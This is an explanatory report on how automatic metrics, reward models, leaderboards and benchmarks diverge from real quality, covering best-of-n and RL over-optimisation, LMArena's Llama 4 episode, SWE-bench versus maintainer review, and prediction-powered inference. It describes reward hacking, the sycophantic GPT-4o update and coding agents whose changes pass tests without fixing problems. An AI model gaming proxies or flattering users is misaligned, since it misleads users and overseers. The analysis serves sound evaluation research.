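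KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*.

With *d* = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold scores, measured as gains over the original model:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* (α − β*d*)
reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* (α − β ln *d*)

Here α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit fades. Each method and each proxy has its own α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to about 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

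The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α / 2β. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2, so the KL divergence is 4 and *n* is about 147.

| Answers to choose from | 1 | 4 | 16 | 147 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 4.00 | 5.91 | 8.21 | 10.00 |
| Gold score | 0 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four. The proxy score still rises throughout the table, because the highest score in a larger set is higher on average, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress. Choosing from just sixteen answers gives 90% of the best possible gain.

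For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, which are also invented values, the peak is 0.74, at a *d* of 7.4 and a KL of about 55. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

In principle, a developer could find the peak from a few human ratings. For best-of-*n*, the true score divided by *d* falls linearly as *d* increases, so scores at *n* = 4 and *n* = 16 are enough to calculate α and β. But small errors in these scores can change the calculated peak considerably. If raters gave the *n* = 16 answers a score of 0.68 instead of 0.72, the calculated peak would move from 147 answers to about 46.

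Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size brought very little improvement. The researchers also tried penalising the language model for moving away from the original, a common precaution in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't give a better gold score for the same KL.

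The gold model is a neural network whose labels lack the inconsistency of human labels, so the exact curves may not hold for human judgement.

Beirami and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, that the KL formula for best-of-*n* is only an upper bound. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of *n* doesn't change its output, so the true KL divergence is zero however large *n* is. The formula overstates the divergence most on tasks with few possible answers.

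Some newer training methods, such as direct preference optimisation, learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that quality still rose and then fell with these methods, often before the model had gone through its training data once. They measured quality with a GPT-4 judge, so the standard was again a model rather than human judgement.

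*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) shows mathematically that a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*, can produce this pattern. It also proposes a procedure for finding the best amount of selection, but the procedure uses some true scores, so it still needs ratings.

### Does a second metric solve the problem?

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when developers build a system using a metric and then evaluate it with the same metric or a related one. They studied two common cases, using a metric to filter training data and using it to choose among candidate translations.

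Developers can select with one metric and evaluate with another, but this works only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose each metric's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: true quality with a variance of 1, an error that both metrics share with a variance of 0.5, and an error of its own with a variance of 0.5. If a developer selects translations that score 3 points above average on the first metric, then on average 1.5 of these points are quality, 0.75 are shared error and 0.75 are the first metric's own error. The second metric's score includes the quality and the shared error, so it rises by an average of 2.25 points, 50% more than the real improvement.

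Metrics trained on the same human ratings are likely to share errors, so optimising for one can make another unreliable. Pombal and colleagues found that interference strongly distorted scores even from metrics that nobody had optimised for. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings of translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding. Neural metrics overestimated the quality of these translations, whether the system had chosen them using the same metric or a different neural one.

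Human raters in the same study preferred translations chosen with a combination of metrics to those chosen with a single one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), however, found that using a group of reward models reduced over-optimisation, especially when each model was pre-trained separately, but didn't eliminate it. The optimised language model still exploited flaws that every model in the group shared.

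Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a correction for evaluating systems when interference is likely. On WMT's 2024 data, it ranked systems more accurately than the best existing metrics in most language pairs, and it also beat the organisers' combination of metrics.

LLM judges can interfere in a similar way. One of the two models that apply the rubric in *Hy-MT3* is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same model, with reasoning switched on, is also one of the systems under test, and it has the highest average score, 94.1. GPT-OSS-120B is a useful second judge because it is not one of those systems. When it scores the translations with the GEMBA prompt, the DeepSeek system drops to fourth place, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The drop is only a reason to suspect bias, because the prompts also differ and first and fourth place are just 0.6 points apart.

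The safest second metric would be one whose errors are unrelated to the first metric's. chrF's agreement with human raters barely changed when the tuned systems were included, which supports reporting it alongside a trained metric, despite its weaknesses. If the two disagree about a tuned system, the developer has a reason to pay for human ratings.

### Challenge sets

If a flaw in a metric rarely affects the scores of ordinary translations, it will hardly lower the metric's correlation with human scores, but a system optimised for the metric can produce many translations that trigger the flaw. Challenge sets test for such flaws directly. Their designers change translations in a known way, so they know in advance how the score should respond.

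CoDrift, one of four challenge sets from 2025 that Lavie and colleagues describe, contains 3,326 translations that start faithfully and then continue with fluent text unrelated to the source. The invented text varies in length and in how close it stays to the topic. The trained metrics COMETKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores. Re-ranking or training with such a metric would do little to stop a system from adding content that isn't in the source.

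GAMBIT+ tests translation metrics for gender bias. Each source text mentions an occupation without giving the person's gender, and each has two translations that differ only in grammatical gender, so both should get practically the same score. All ten of the tested metrics that take the translation as input showed statistically significant differences between the two scores. The average gap was below 4% for several metrics but above 70% for rankedCOMET and above 100% for UvA-MT. rankedCOMET replaces COMET-22's scores with ranks, which may magnify small differences. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners. A system optimised for such a metric could learn the stereotype even if human raters never asked for it.

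Metrics can also pass these tests. Kocmi and colleagues found that a system could not raise its score from a large version of COMETKiwi by copying the source instead of translating it. Human translations scored 0.55 on average and untranslated source texts 0.23. Translations with the first half replaced by source text scored 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 for translations with that half left out.

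But the result doesn't hold for every kind of text. On another set, made up of informal posts with spellings such as "mooooorreeee", COMETKiwi gave some systems higher scores for copying the stretched word. Passing a challenge set rules out only the flaw its designers thought of, in texts like the ones they used. Failing one is more informative, though it doesn't show how often real systems would produce the error.

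The 2026 programme from Machine Translate lists more work of this kind, including an audit of how metrics treat omissions and additions, and another study of gender bias across occupations.

### Leaderboards and human votes

Developers can also optimise for human votes. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a rating of 1417 on LMArena, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rating was for an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and that tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

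LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. Visitors preferred the experimental version's answers, and nothing suggests that their votes were false, but a developer who chose the downloadable model because of its rank would have relied on votes for another model. Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, had already lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth. That drop would have warned a careful reader, but it was far smaller than the gap to the downloadable model's 32nd place.

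Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was wider. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes the best one gains from luck as well as quality. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is. If the versions' true strength also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 28 points above average, and about half of that lead will be real.

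The paper's other main complaint is that arena data is shared unequally. It estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. To test whether arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its MMLU score didn't improve, so the model seems to have learned what wins this kind of comparison rather than becoming more knowledgeable.

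LMArena disputed several of these claims. It objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and fixed prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure gains in real votes. It also said that the paper undercounted open models, that any developer could test privately, and that LMArena publishes a score only for the model a company releases. In its view, the paper's simulation of private testing treated real differences between versions as luck.

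Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on its reputation for fairness. The objection about Arena-Hard is sound, although Arena-Hard agrees closely with arena rankings, so some gain in votes is likely. The point about private testing depends on which votes count towards the published rating. If only votes cast after the company has chosen a version count, the part of its lead that came from luck disappears. The rest remains, because a company that can test 27 versions will usually find a more popular one than a company that can test only one.

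## Benchmark scores and results in real use

A high score can mislead even when nobody has tuned the system to the metric. The test may leave out something that users need. People may give the model too little information or ignore its good advice. They may also like an answer that doesn't help them. A more complete test can cover the missing requirements, but researchers need a study with people to see how they use a model, and often a longer study to see whether they benefit.

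### Code changes that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent gets a project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change to fix it. A program then runs the tests that came with the original human fix. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the change and decide whether to merge it into the project.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares passing the benchmark's tests with being accepted by a project's maintainers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.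 It counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. In a small check that supported this, maintainers reviewed failing changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

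The models' average score was 35 points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when tests did, or 24 points lower after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. These figures imply that about 58% of the changes passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the changes that passed the tests, or nearly six in ten after the adjustment.

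The adjustment is rough because it is based on 47 human changes. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such changes could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Some changes solved the problem but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, neither of which the tests check. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. A third group didn't properly fix the problem, so the tests had missed errors in the behaviour they were supposed to check. The mix of these faults differed between models. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was hardly higher, because many of its additional passing changes were poorly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality,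 where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
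| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both standards put Claude 4.5 Sonnet first, but they rank the middle three models in opposite orders. The reversal could be due to chance, since the tasks vary too little in length for precise estimates. Still, a developer choosing among these three would have had no good reason to rely on the test results.

The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer's comments, and METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. In METR's earlier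 study of 18 tasks, *Research Update* (2025), inadequate tests were one reason working code was not ready to use.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. METR's small check suggests that this was rare on its three projects. But a benchmark's pass rate can be affected both by correct solutions that fail and by incorrect ones that pass, and a plausible pass rate doesn't show that either error is small.

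### Adding the maintainers' requirements to the test

The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025. For newer models, the closest thing to a replication is a benchmark that tries to account for what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for the coding company Cognition, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also listed the faults that would make them reject a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and other changes get a weighted score for qualities such as readability.

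In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. One task was to add a new function to print warnings. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. A test that checks only the program's current output can't detect this inconsistency, because the output is correct. But if a maintainer later changed where the function sends its text, the remaining lines of these warnings would end up in the wrong place.

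These scores don't show whether the gap that METR found has narrowed. The designers chose difficult tasks, a language model grades some of the criteria, and nobody asked maintainers to review the finished changes independently. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a stake in what the benchmark rewards. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted sources containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

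Even a maintainer's decision to merge a change is a proxy for whether the code does what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Of the 30 merged changes the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The tests that came with these changes also passed on the old, slow code in 17 of 28 cases, so they were no evidence that the change had worked. FrontierCode guards against this by requiring the agent's tests to fail on the original code.

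Merging also depends on who submits the change. In the same study, projects merged 41% of the agents' changes and 80% of comparable human ones. When a reviewer had approved the change, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%. Without an approval, they were 12% and 61%. A likely reason is that many human contributors are trusted project members who can merge their own work. A raw comparison of merge rates would therefore exaggerate the difference in quality between agents and people.

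### Medical advice with a patient in between

Patients using a language model can get a medical question wrong even when the model can answer it correctly. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage (The Express Tribune, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*). Members of the public read a scenario, then had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly Google.

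When given the full text of the scenarios, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that, among the 1,298 participants, those who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. About 45% of these participants chose the right course of action, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*. The control group did no worse on either measure.

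The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out important symptoms. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Two others had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote that the headache had come on suddenly was told to go to hospital at once. The other, who called it "terrible" but didn't mention the sudden start, was advised to rest in a dark room.

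Better descriptions alone would not have closed the gap. If half of the failures came from incomplete descriptions, and full descriptions would have fixed all of them, the share of correct conditions would have risen from 34.5% to about 67%, still far below 94.9%. The models also gave some misleading information, often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and changed their advice when the wording changed slightly. Some users misunderstood or ignored what they read.

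Developers often test a chatbot on simulated patients to avoid the cost of a trial. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that neither existing benchmarks nor such simulations predicted the problems with real users. Real people often left out relevant facts that simulated patients tended to supply, so the simulations missed one of the main causes of failure.

The benchmarks failed to predict how well people would do, but a trial with three models could hardly show whether benchmarks can at least identify the best chatbot for patients. The participants were also acting out invented illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms differently.

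### Have newer chatbots closed the gap?

The models in the trial are old, and OpenAI told the newspaper that its current ones are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. This is promising because doctors rely heavily on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions before it gives advice, and tries this on models similar to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Such a test would be cheap, but only another trial with people can show whether they make better decisions with the current models.

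Recent results on urgency are less encouraging. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. These results are harder to interpret because clinicians wrote the case descriptions and no patients took part.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines that result and argues that the test's format, such as whether the model must pick from a list of options or can answer freely, changes the measured failure rate. In open-weight models, internal features related to medicine responded to the patient's story in both formats but were inactive at the point where the model picked an option. The researchers don't conclude that natural conversation would solve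 the problem. A test without real users can therefore make a chatbot look better than it is, as in the Oxford trial, or possibly worse.

### Do better coding models make programmers faster?

Programmers can check a model's code by running it, so they might benefit more directly from a better model. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. One group worked without help, and everyone else used one of seven models, either to complete code as they typed or to answer questions in a chat window. The model's input included the task only if the participant described it.

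The table covers the three model families the researchers tested in both forms. The group without help averaged 400 seconds per task.

| | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 34B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Code completions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat answers copied from | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

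The time savings follow the models' order on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, but they aren't proportional to the scores. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8% faster. GPT-4o's users weren't detectably faster than GPT-3.5's.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop helping users after a certain point. Their data are compatible with this but don't establish it. With about 30 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference between GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B runs from 11% slower to 25% faster with GPT-3.5. No group completed significantly more tasks than the group without help, which may be because the sessions were short.

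The models helped least with the kind of problem in HumanEval. Participants with a model spent 26% less time on data manipulation and 17% less on editing existing code, but 11% more on algorithmic problems, some of which came from the benchmark.

Users' reactions were a worse guide to speed than the benchmark was. CodeLlama 34B saved far more time than the 7B version, yet people accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. They complained that its completions didn't fit the rest of their code, and its chat answers took about ten seconds instead of five. Acceptance is also a crude measure, because programmers often accept a suggestion to read it properly and then delete it. When the researchers checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later, both GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B did better than the 7B model, as they had on time saved. A company that already logs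 acceptances could collect this better proxy with almost no extra work.

### Experienced developers and newer models

Results for students on short exercises may not apply to professionals. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools, mainly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took about 20% longer with AI. The best models at the time solved 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so AI could slow developers down despite respectable benchmark scores. METR thinks this is slightly less surprising because code can pass tests without meeting maintainers' standards.

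Newer tools have probably reversed the result. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports METR's second experiment, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers who had taken part before needed 18% less time (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these estimates unreliable and likely to understate the benefit. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI may help most. Tasks are also hard to time when a developer has several agents working at once. Fair comparison groups become harder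 to find as these tools become more useful, so the best kind of evidence may become scarcer as the benchmarks improve.

On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks its users mostly had to work with the older Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard found that developers' merge rates barely changed. Five model upgrades in 2026 didn't reliably raise the amount of merged work either. Starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference than having a better model.

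The higher-scoring model may still have been better. The amount of merged work may depend more on reviewers' time than on coding speed, and it doesn't measure the difficulty or quality of the work. Developers may also have put off their hardest tasks until Fable 5 returned. But a company that expected a benchmark gain to produce more finished work would not have seen that increase.

One possible reason is that benchmark tasks make up only part of the job. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which professional programmers worked with an agent. In the third of sessions with at least three user messages, programmers kept switching between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and running things, whereas a typical benchmark sets a single well-defined problem. In a trial on 700 benchmark tasks, giving the agent the work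 in several steps roughly doubled the cost without consistently changing the success rate, so two agents with the same score could cost very different amounts to use. Three public collections of conversations had different patterns again, so no single benchmark can be realistic for everybody.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had begun withdrawing it by 28 April.

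OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release. Offline tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy specifically. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the positive results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

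The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but the update had also added thumbs ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If so, training and testing shared a bias towards agreeable answers. A similar problem arises when developers tune a translation system to one metric and evaluate it with a related one. Testing with more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have corrected any such bias.

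Schultzberg's method for validating offline evaluations treats the outcome of an A/B test as the true endpoint. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, that outcome was itself a surrogate, because OpenAI wanted to know whether the new version was good for people. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

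Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of conversations concern a risky personal decision and that an update makes the advice worse in a tenth of these. Only one conversation in 500 gets worse, and the user may even give it a thumbs-up. But with 500 million users each having one conversation a week, that is a million worse conversations weekly. A developer would have to test such conversations separately, with people who know what good advice looks like.

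OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looks good. A test for sycophancy is easy to justify now that the problem is known, but beforehand only the expert testers' impressions gave any warning. Those impressions are a proxy too, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had disliked an update that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell from its account how much weight to give their doubts next time.

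## Combining an automatic metric with a small human sample

A developer can score every output with an automatic metric and have people rate a small random sample. The developer uses the sample to estimate the metric's average error, then subtracts that error from the metric's average score across all outputs. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Its estimates are right on average even if the metric is badly biased, but it often needs only modestly fewer human ratings than an evaluation that uses human ratings alone.

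### How the correction works

Suppose a developer wants to know the average score people would give a chatbot's answers to 10,000 prompts (the numbers are invented). An LLM judge scores all the answers, and people rate a random sample of 100. On the 9,900 unrated answers, the judge's average is 78. On the 100 rated answers, the judge's average is 75 and the human average is 70. The judge's scores are about 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 5 = 73.

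If the metric is only loosely related to human scores, this full correction can add more noise than it removes. The general formula therefore gives the metric a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (metric's average on unrated outputs) + average over rated outputs of (human score − λ × metric score).

A weight of 1 gives the 73 above. A weight of 0 ignores the judge and gives the human average, 70, and a weight of 0.5 gives 71.5. The same formula can also be written as

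estimate = human average + λ × (metric's average on unrated outputs − metric's average on rated outputs).

In the example, the judge scored the unrated answers 3 points higher than the rated ones. This suggests that the raters happened to get slightly worse answers, so the estimate moves up from 70.

The second form also shows why the estimate is unbiased. Because people rated a random sample, the metric's two averages have the same expected value, whatever the metric measures. For any fixed λ, the added term is therefore zero on average, so it leaves the human average unbiased. If a judge scores every answer 20 points too high, both averages rise by 20 and the error cancels.

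To compare two systems, the developer replaces each score with the difference between the systems' scores for the same input. The metric and the raters can use different scales because λ also converts one scale to the other.

### How many ratings it saves

If there are plenty of unrated outputs, the metric's average over them is almost exact. The remaining uncertainty comes from averaging (human score − λ × metric score) over the rated outputs. The best λ is then the slope of the line that predicts human scores from metric scores, and what remains is the part of the human scores that the metric can't predict. If *r* is the correlation between the two, this part has a share of 1 − *r*² of the variance, so

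variance of the combined estimate = (1 − *r*²) × variance of the human average.

The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so the developer can reduce the number of ratings by a fraction *r*² without losing precision. If the correlation *r* is 0.5, the reduction is 25%, and 375 ratings with the metric give the same precision as 500 without it.

| Correlation with human scores | Ratings saved | Ratings that do the work of 500 |
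|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 455 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 375 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 255 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 95 |

The exact saving is *r*² × *U* / (*n* + *U*), where *n* is the number of rated outputs and *U* the number of unrated ones. With a correlation of 0.5 and 1,000 unrated outputs, the developer would need about 410 ratings. With 10,000 unrated outputs, the developer would need about 380, and scoring more outputs with the metric could not reduce that below 375.

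### Tests on six translation datasets

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six datasets from WMT's 2022 to 2024 competitions. Each dataset has human scores for 11 to 17 systems on more than 1,000 inputs, so they could treat the average difference in human scores over the whole dataset as the true difference between two systems. They drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with those scores hidden, repeating the draw 1,000 times for each sample size.

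A 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference in 95% of such trials. Intervals from GEMBA scores alone contained it in only about 30%. They were very narrow because they used so many outputs, but many were centred on the wrong value. The combined intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

Scoring more outputs with a metric doesn't always make up for the metric's bias. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, a significance test on MetricX scores for 880 inputs detected some real differences less often than a test on human scores for 80 of those inputs.

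Adding an automatic metric only slightly reduced the number of human ratings needed. Averaged over all pairs of systems, the best metric on each dataset reduced it by 9.3% to 18.6%, so 407 to 454 ratings would be enough where 500 were needed without the metric. BLEU reduced it by 0.3% to 4.3%. All these metrics date from 2024 or earlier, and a current LLM judge might reduce it more.

The savings are small partly because comparing two systems depends on how well the differences in their metric scores correlate with the differences in their human scores. Averaged over metrics and pairs of systems, this correlation was 0.17 to 0.25, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for the scores of single systems. Metrics can often predict that a difficult text will get a low human score, but this doesn't help when the text is equally difficult for both systems. A company that only wants to estimate the average quality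 of one system would probably save more.

Having people rate both systems on the same inputs can save more ratings than any of these metrics. With human scores alone, using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. Using the same inputs therefore saves roughly 14% to 64% of the ratings at no extra cost.

### Choosing a metric by what it saves

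Gao, Sicilia and Shi score metrics by how many human ratings they save, using the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. For each pair of systems, they calculate the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on each input, then square the correlation between these differences across inputs. The ratio is the average of these squares over all pairs. Calculating it requires only rated outputs. A ratio of 0.15 means the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by about 15%.

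They checked the ratio by counting how many ratings a test needed to detect each difference 80% of the time, with and without the metric. Across metrics, the total ratings saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

Ranking metrics by the ratio often gives a different order from ranking them by system-level agreement with raters. The table shows some of the 34 metrics on the 2023 English–Chinese data.

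| Metric | System-level agreement (SPA) | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 0.925 | 18.6% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.919 | 9.0% |
| MetricX-23 | 0.908 | 6.1% |
| BLEU | 0.753 | 0.3% |
| prismSrc | 0.549 | 7.4% |

prismSrc came last for system-level agreement, barely above chance, yet it saved more ratings than MetricX-23. Suppose a metric overrates system A by 10 points relative to system B on every input but otherwise matches the raters exactly. It picks the wrong winner whenever B is better by less than 10 points. But its score differences correlate perfectly with the human ones, so a few ratings are enough to measure the bias and remove it. Conversely, a metric whose large random errors average out can rank systems well and still save very few ratings.

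Even a metric whose differences go in the opposite direction from the raters' can reduce the number of human ratings needed, because λ can be negative. The researchers therefore warn against treating the ratio as a measure of agreement. A developer who has no human ratings should still choose a metric by its agreement with raters.

### A limit when the judge is no better than the model

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how many expert labels such corrections can save when developers test a new model that may be better than the judge. They assumed that every output is either right or wrong, that experts can supply the true label, and that the judge's verdict costs less than an expert's.

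They first show why the verdicts need correcting even when the judge seems accurate. A judge that agrees with the true labels on 85% of answers could make all its mistakes in the same direction, so a model's score could be 15 points too high or too low. If the errors for two models go in opposite directions, the judge could rank the models wrongly even when their true scores are almost 30 points apart.

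This can penalize strong models most. Suppose a judge answers two-option questions and marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong. Several new models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer counts as a mistake, so the judge ranks the best model last. Random mistakes do much less harm. When the researchers simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, the ranking of models on MMLU hardly changed.

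A sample of true labels removes the bias, but there is a limit to how many labels a judge can save. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight, provided that the labelled outputs are a simple random sample. If the judge also agrees with the true labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is at most 0.5, so it can save at most half of the labels.

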